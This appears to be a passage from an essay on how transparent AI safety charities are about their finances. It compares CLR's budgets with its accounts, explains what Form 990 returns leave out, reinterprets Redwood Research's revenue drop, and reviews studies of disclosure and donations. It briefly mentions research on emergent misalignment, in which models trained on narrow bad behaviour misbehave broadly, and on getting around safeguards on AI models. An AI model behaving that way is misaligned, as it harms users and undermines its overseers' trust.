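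The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gives donors the most information. Its *Transparency* page has spending plans for 2021 to 2025 and a section on activities for every year since 2019. CLR updated the page in October 2026, but the latest spending plan was still for 2025. Donors can download CLR's accounts for 2022 to 2024 from the Charity Commission for England and Wales, on its *Center on Long-Term Risk* page.

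| | FAR.AI | MATS | CLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns or accounts | Form 990, 2022–2024 | Form 990-N, 2023 | Accounts, 2022–2024 (on the regulator's site) |
| Budgets | None | None | 2021–2025 |
| Activity reports | Elsewhere on its site | None on the page | 2019–2025 |
| Gifts by donor | None | 2024–2026 | Main donors, without amounts |

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) publishes enough detail to compare its plans with what happened. *CLR Budget 2024* gives a middle estimate of £2.26 million for spending, excluding its grantmaking fund. CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) gives an audited figure of £2.22 million on the same basis.

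The totals almost match, but CLR's spending within them differed from its budget. It budgeted £1.26 million for employees and recorded staff costs of about £857,000. It budgeted £324,000 for its office and spent £602,000 on rent and maintenance. CLR was giving up its lease that year, and also recorded £115,000 for repairs to the premises and £282,000 of depreciation, mostly because it was writing off the office's fittings early. The categories don't correspond exactly, and a small part of the budget belonged to a Swiss partner charity. Still, a donor who divided CLR's 2024 research by its 2024 spending would be using a figure that partly reflects the cost of leaving the office.

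The following year is easier to judge. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Budget* came to about £1.5 million, including £153,000 for computing and paid online workers. At the end of 2024, CLR had about £2.3 million in the bank after debts, enough to cover a little over eighteen months of that budget, which is roughly Larks's limit. But the accounts showing the bank balance didn't reach the regulator until 31 October 2025, ten months later.

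The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes CLR's part in the first paper on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. CLR also led work on a simple technique for preventing this. Much of its research on when to intervene against the worst risks remained private. A donor could still compare the public papers with the £1.5 million budget, as Larks would have done, but could not tell what any one line of research had cost, because CLR's budget and accounts divide costs into items like salaries and rent.

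### What a Form 990 leaves out

Most American charities have no regulator's page like CLR's, and donors rely on the Form 990, the yearly return that most tax-exempt organisations file with the US tax authority. A charity with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can file a shorter version, and one with less than $50,000 in revenue only has to file the 990-N. The full form lists revenue, expenses, assets, debts and senior staff pay, and describes the main programmes. The news organisation ProPublica republishes these returns in a free database.

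A donor can use FAR.AI's 2024 tax return to judge how urgently it needs money. According to Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*, which copies ProPublica's data, FAR.AI took in $24.3 million that year, almost all of it in contributions, and spent $8.6 million. It ended the year with $22.5 million in net assets (what it owned minus what it owed). That would cover more than two and a half years of spending at the 2024 rate, so by Larks's standard another gift would not look urgent.

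But some of this money may not have been free to spend. Open Philanthropy announced $1.8 million over two years for events and outreach in *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024), and also gave $1.7 million over three years for the shared office. Grants like these can add to a charity's net assets while being reserved for particular projects in later years.

It is also hard to say how much research the $8.6 million bought. *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024) describes studies of how AI agents form plans and of ways around the safeguards on OpenAI's models. It also covers workshops in Vienna and the San Francisco Bay Area, and meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. A separate project ran those meetings under FAR.AI's fiscal sponsorship, meaning FAR.AI received the project's donations and handled its accounts. Dividing the number of FAR.AI's papers by its total expenses would therefore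 count the workshops and meetings as research spending.

Salaries, including those of executives, made up only about 23% of FAR.AI's expenses. Longterm Wiki suggests that this could reflect lean operations or a lot of money passed on to others. It could also reflect FAR.AI's use of independent contractors, whose fees would not count as salaries. The return is more informative about the consulting promise. FAR.AI's income from all services was 1.8% of revenue, well under the 10% cap, though a donation from an AI company would appear under contributions.

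Sponsored projects don't file their own Form 990. FAR.AI was a sponsored project for most of 2022, and MATS's money went through BERI until 2024. University centres like CHAI don't file separately from their universities either. The returns are also old by the time donors see them. MIRI signed its *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, in November 2025. A donor giving in December needs more current figures, like the ones Larks got by email.

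### Redwood Research's missing revenue

A single year's tax return can also mislead. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentary on the funding of AI safety groups, opens with Redwood Research, a Berkeley group that studies how to manage AI systems that might act against human interests. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The commentary argues from this drop that such groups depend on very few funders, and says that Redwood's work continued after the contributions stopped.

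The revenue figures are correct, but the four years of returns in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* look much less alarming:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.90 million | $2.34 million | $11.56 million |
| 2022 | $12.05 million | $12.76 million | $10.85 million |
| 2023 | $10.04 million | $12.59 million | $8.30 million |
| 2024 | $0.02 million | $2.92 million | $6.50 million |

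Redwood received about $36.0 million over the four years and spent $30.6 million. After a year with almost no revenue, it still had enough money for more than two years at its 2024 rate of spending.

Accounting rules can produce this pattern. An American charity usually records a firm promise of money as revenue in the year the funder makes it, even if the payments arrive later. If a funder promises $3 million for three years of work, the charity may report $3 million of revenue in the first year and none in the next two, while spending $1 million in each. It then reports a $2 million surplus followed by two $1 million deficits, although nothing has gone wrong. Redwood's returns do not show that this happened, and a large advance payment would look much the same. The commentary acknowledges that a grant cycle may have ended.

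The commentary also cites a fall in Redwood's assets from $12 million to $6.5 million, which took one year, not two as it states. Redwood's liabilities fell by about two thirds as much, so its net assets fell by only $1.8 million.

Redwood's spending changed much more, falling by more than three quarters in 2024 after several technical staff left during 2023. In 2022 Redwood employed a head of operations for Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers. By 2023 this person and two other managers were paid partly by a related organisation, so some of the activity had probably moved there. Redwood was much smaller by 2024 and needed much less money.

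Contributions of $9,659 could not support even the smaller Redwood for long, so a donor would still have been right to ask when the next large grant was coming. But low revenue alone is weak evidence that a charity is in trouble. MIRI took in about $1.5 million in 2024 and spent $6.5 million, but it still had $15.2 million left.

### Do donors reward disclosure?

Charity Navigator's *Redwood Research Group Inc* page gives Redwood a zero for not posting its tax return on its own website, although anyone can read the return at ProPublica. Such ratings are based on the assumption that donors care about openness, and some evidence supports it.

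*Determinants and Consequences of Nonprofit Transparency* (Harris and Neely, 2021) studied American nonprofits of many kinds using data from GuideStar, an online charity database. GuideStar awards a seal to nonprofits that volunteer more information than the Form 990 requires. The study started with more than 14,000 organisations and examined about 6,300 more closely, comparing those that earned a seal in 2012 or 2013 with those that did not (Harold, 2020, *Research shows nonprofit transparency matters*). The organisations with seals averaged 53% more in contributions the following year.

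Better-run charities may be more willing to disclose, and donors might have given them more anyway. Harris and Neely found that transparent charities tended to have stronger governance, better performance and more professional staff. They tried to allow for this by adjusting for how likely each charity was to be transparent. According to The NonProfit Times' *Accountants Prove Transparency Boosts Giving*, they also controlled for size, fundraising costs and ratings from other bodies, and the link between transparency and donations remained strong.

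Sato (2025), in *Transparency boosts contributions to nonprofits—by 62%*, found a similar gap in a newer set of 148,786 nonprofits, and almost the same gap among small organisations. Sato works for Candid, which now runs GuideStar and issues the seals, so it has an interest in the result. Candid estimates that the lowest seal takes about fifteen minutes to earn, and that little work is unlikely to raise a charity's income by half. Charities that get a seal are probably also working harder at fundraising, in ways that the controls miss.

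The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Transparency Boosts Donations, Even for Struggling Charities, Study Finds* (2019) reports that in Harris and Neely's data, even poor performers received more donations after becoming more transparent. This is encouraging for charities with bad news to share, but it may also mean that some donors respond to the seal without reading the disclosures behind it. Larks, by contrast, used disclosures to identify charities that did not deserve the money.

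Either way, the findings may not apply to AI safety. A seal helps a donor who has no other way to learn about a charity. But Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures provided nearly all of MATS's income in 2025, and funders in that position can ask for the figures they want.

### Why Larks stopped

*Larks's Quick takes* (Larks, 2022) gave several reasons for ending the review after six years: large funders were dominant, the review took a great deal of time, and Larks was busy and had many conflicts of interest. Larks had also written it partly to stay involved in the community, and no longer needed it for that.

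Larks thought that a small donor now had three options, and that a review could do little to help with any of them. The first was to give to a large organisation already supported by Open Philanthropy or FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange then connected with very large donations. Funging, in which one donor's gift replaces another's, would be almost total. If a charity needs $1 million and a large funder will cover any shortfall, a gift of $1,000 saves the funder $1,000 and the charity's budget stays the same, so the donor might as well pick any such organisation.

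A small donor could instead choose a large organisation that these funders had turned down, but would have a high chance of being wrong. The only other option was a small organisation the funders had never heard of, and Larks probably couldn't help with those either.

This is a strong argument, but it depends on the large funders staying rich and usually being right. FTX collapsed less than three months later. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the collapse ended roughly $32 million a year in AI safety grants. Some groups that had not needed small donors in August may have needed them badly by December. Large funders can also change their minds, as Open Philanthropy apparently did about MIRI, so a donor who disagrees with one of their rejections may have a reasonable case.

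Nuño Sempere, who had reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants, replied that whether the review was worth writing now depended on large funders reading it and changing their minds. Sempere suggested that Larks hire a research assistant, since few others had investigated the whole field in depth. Ozzie Gooen agreed that the reviews might be worth more than ever because there were more decisions to inform, though Larks's time had also become more valuable.

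Sempere seems right that a review that moved even 1% of a large funder's grants could matter more than one that guided every small donor. But it would have to offer the funder something new, and a funder can already see budgets and plans that charities do not publish. The useful part would probably have been Larks's independent reading of the papers. An assistant would have saved Larks time but would not have reduced the conflicts of interest.

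Many small donors now rely on someone else to evaluate charities. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* promotes a fund run by the grantmaker Longview, and tells donors that they can support good organisations without looking into budgets, track records or the chance that someone else would have funded them. Those topics are most of what Larks's review covered. A charity's public reporting therefore matters less to these donors than what it tells Longview.

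### The case for asking the public

In *Public Fundraising has Positive Externalities*, Larks (2023) gave another reason for charities to explain themselves to small donors. Larks argued that charities undervalue public appeals because they count only the money raised. Most people who read an appeal don't give, but some may support a different group, apply for a job in the field a few years later or mention the idea to friends.

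Public appeals also attract criticism. A charity with one or two large donors has little need to justify itself to anyone else, and a foundation that rejects it is unlikely to explain its faults at length. Strangers on a forum are more likely to do so. Staff may find this criticism unpleasant, but it can improve the charity's plans and help other people avoid funding bad ones. Larks concluded that charities probably expose themselves to less scrutiny than would be best for everyone. The main risk Larks saw was that charities would drift towards whatever was easiest to raise money for.

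Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism had found that large donors would study a complicated plan, explain their doubts and listen to the answers, while small donors had to be convinced almost immediately. Another commenter, who had spent summers knocking on doors for a health charity, doubted that the general public would offer much useful criticism. Both objections seem fair for ordinary appeals, but they are weaker for an appeal on a specialist forum, where readers of Larks's reviews had caught missing papers and a mistake about BERI's board.

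A third commenter was suspicious of any group that asked for money, wondering whether better-informed funders had already passed it over. A charity can partly address this concern by disclosing who has funded it and who has declined. *Appealing to the Public* suggests that organisations should also name the milestones they expect to reach and the results donors will be able to observe. Organisations unwilling to share this information should consider whether they are ready to ask the community for money. Few organisations were asking. A commenter on *Appealing to the Public* wrote in October 2024 that most of the groups they knew got the vast majority of their money from a handful of institutions.

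The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is one of the exceptions. In its 2025 appeal, CLR asked for $400,000, described the year's research and staff departures, and listed the people it hoped to hire. This is close to the short yearly document that Larks, in 2016, had wanted from every charity. But CLR did not include its total budget for 2026, so readers could not tell how much of that year's work the $400,000 would pay for.
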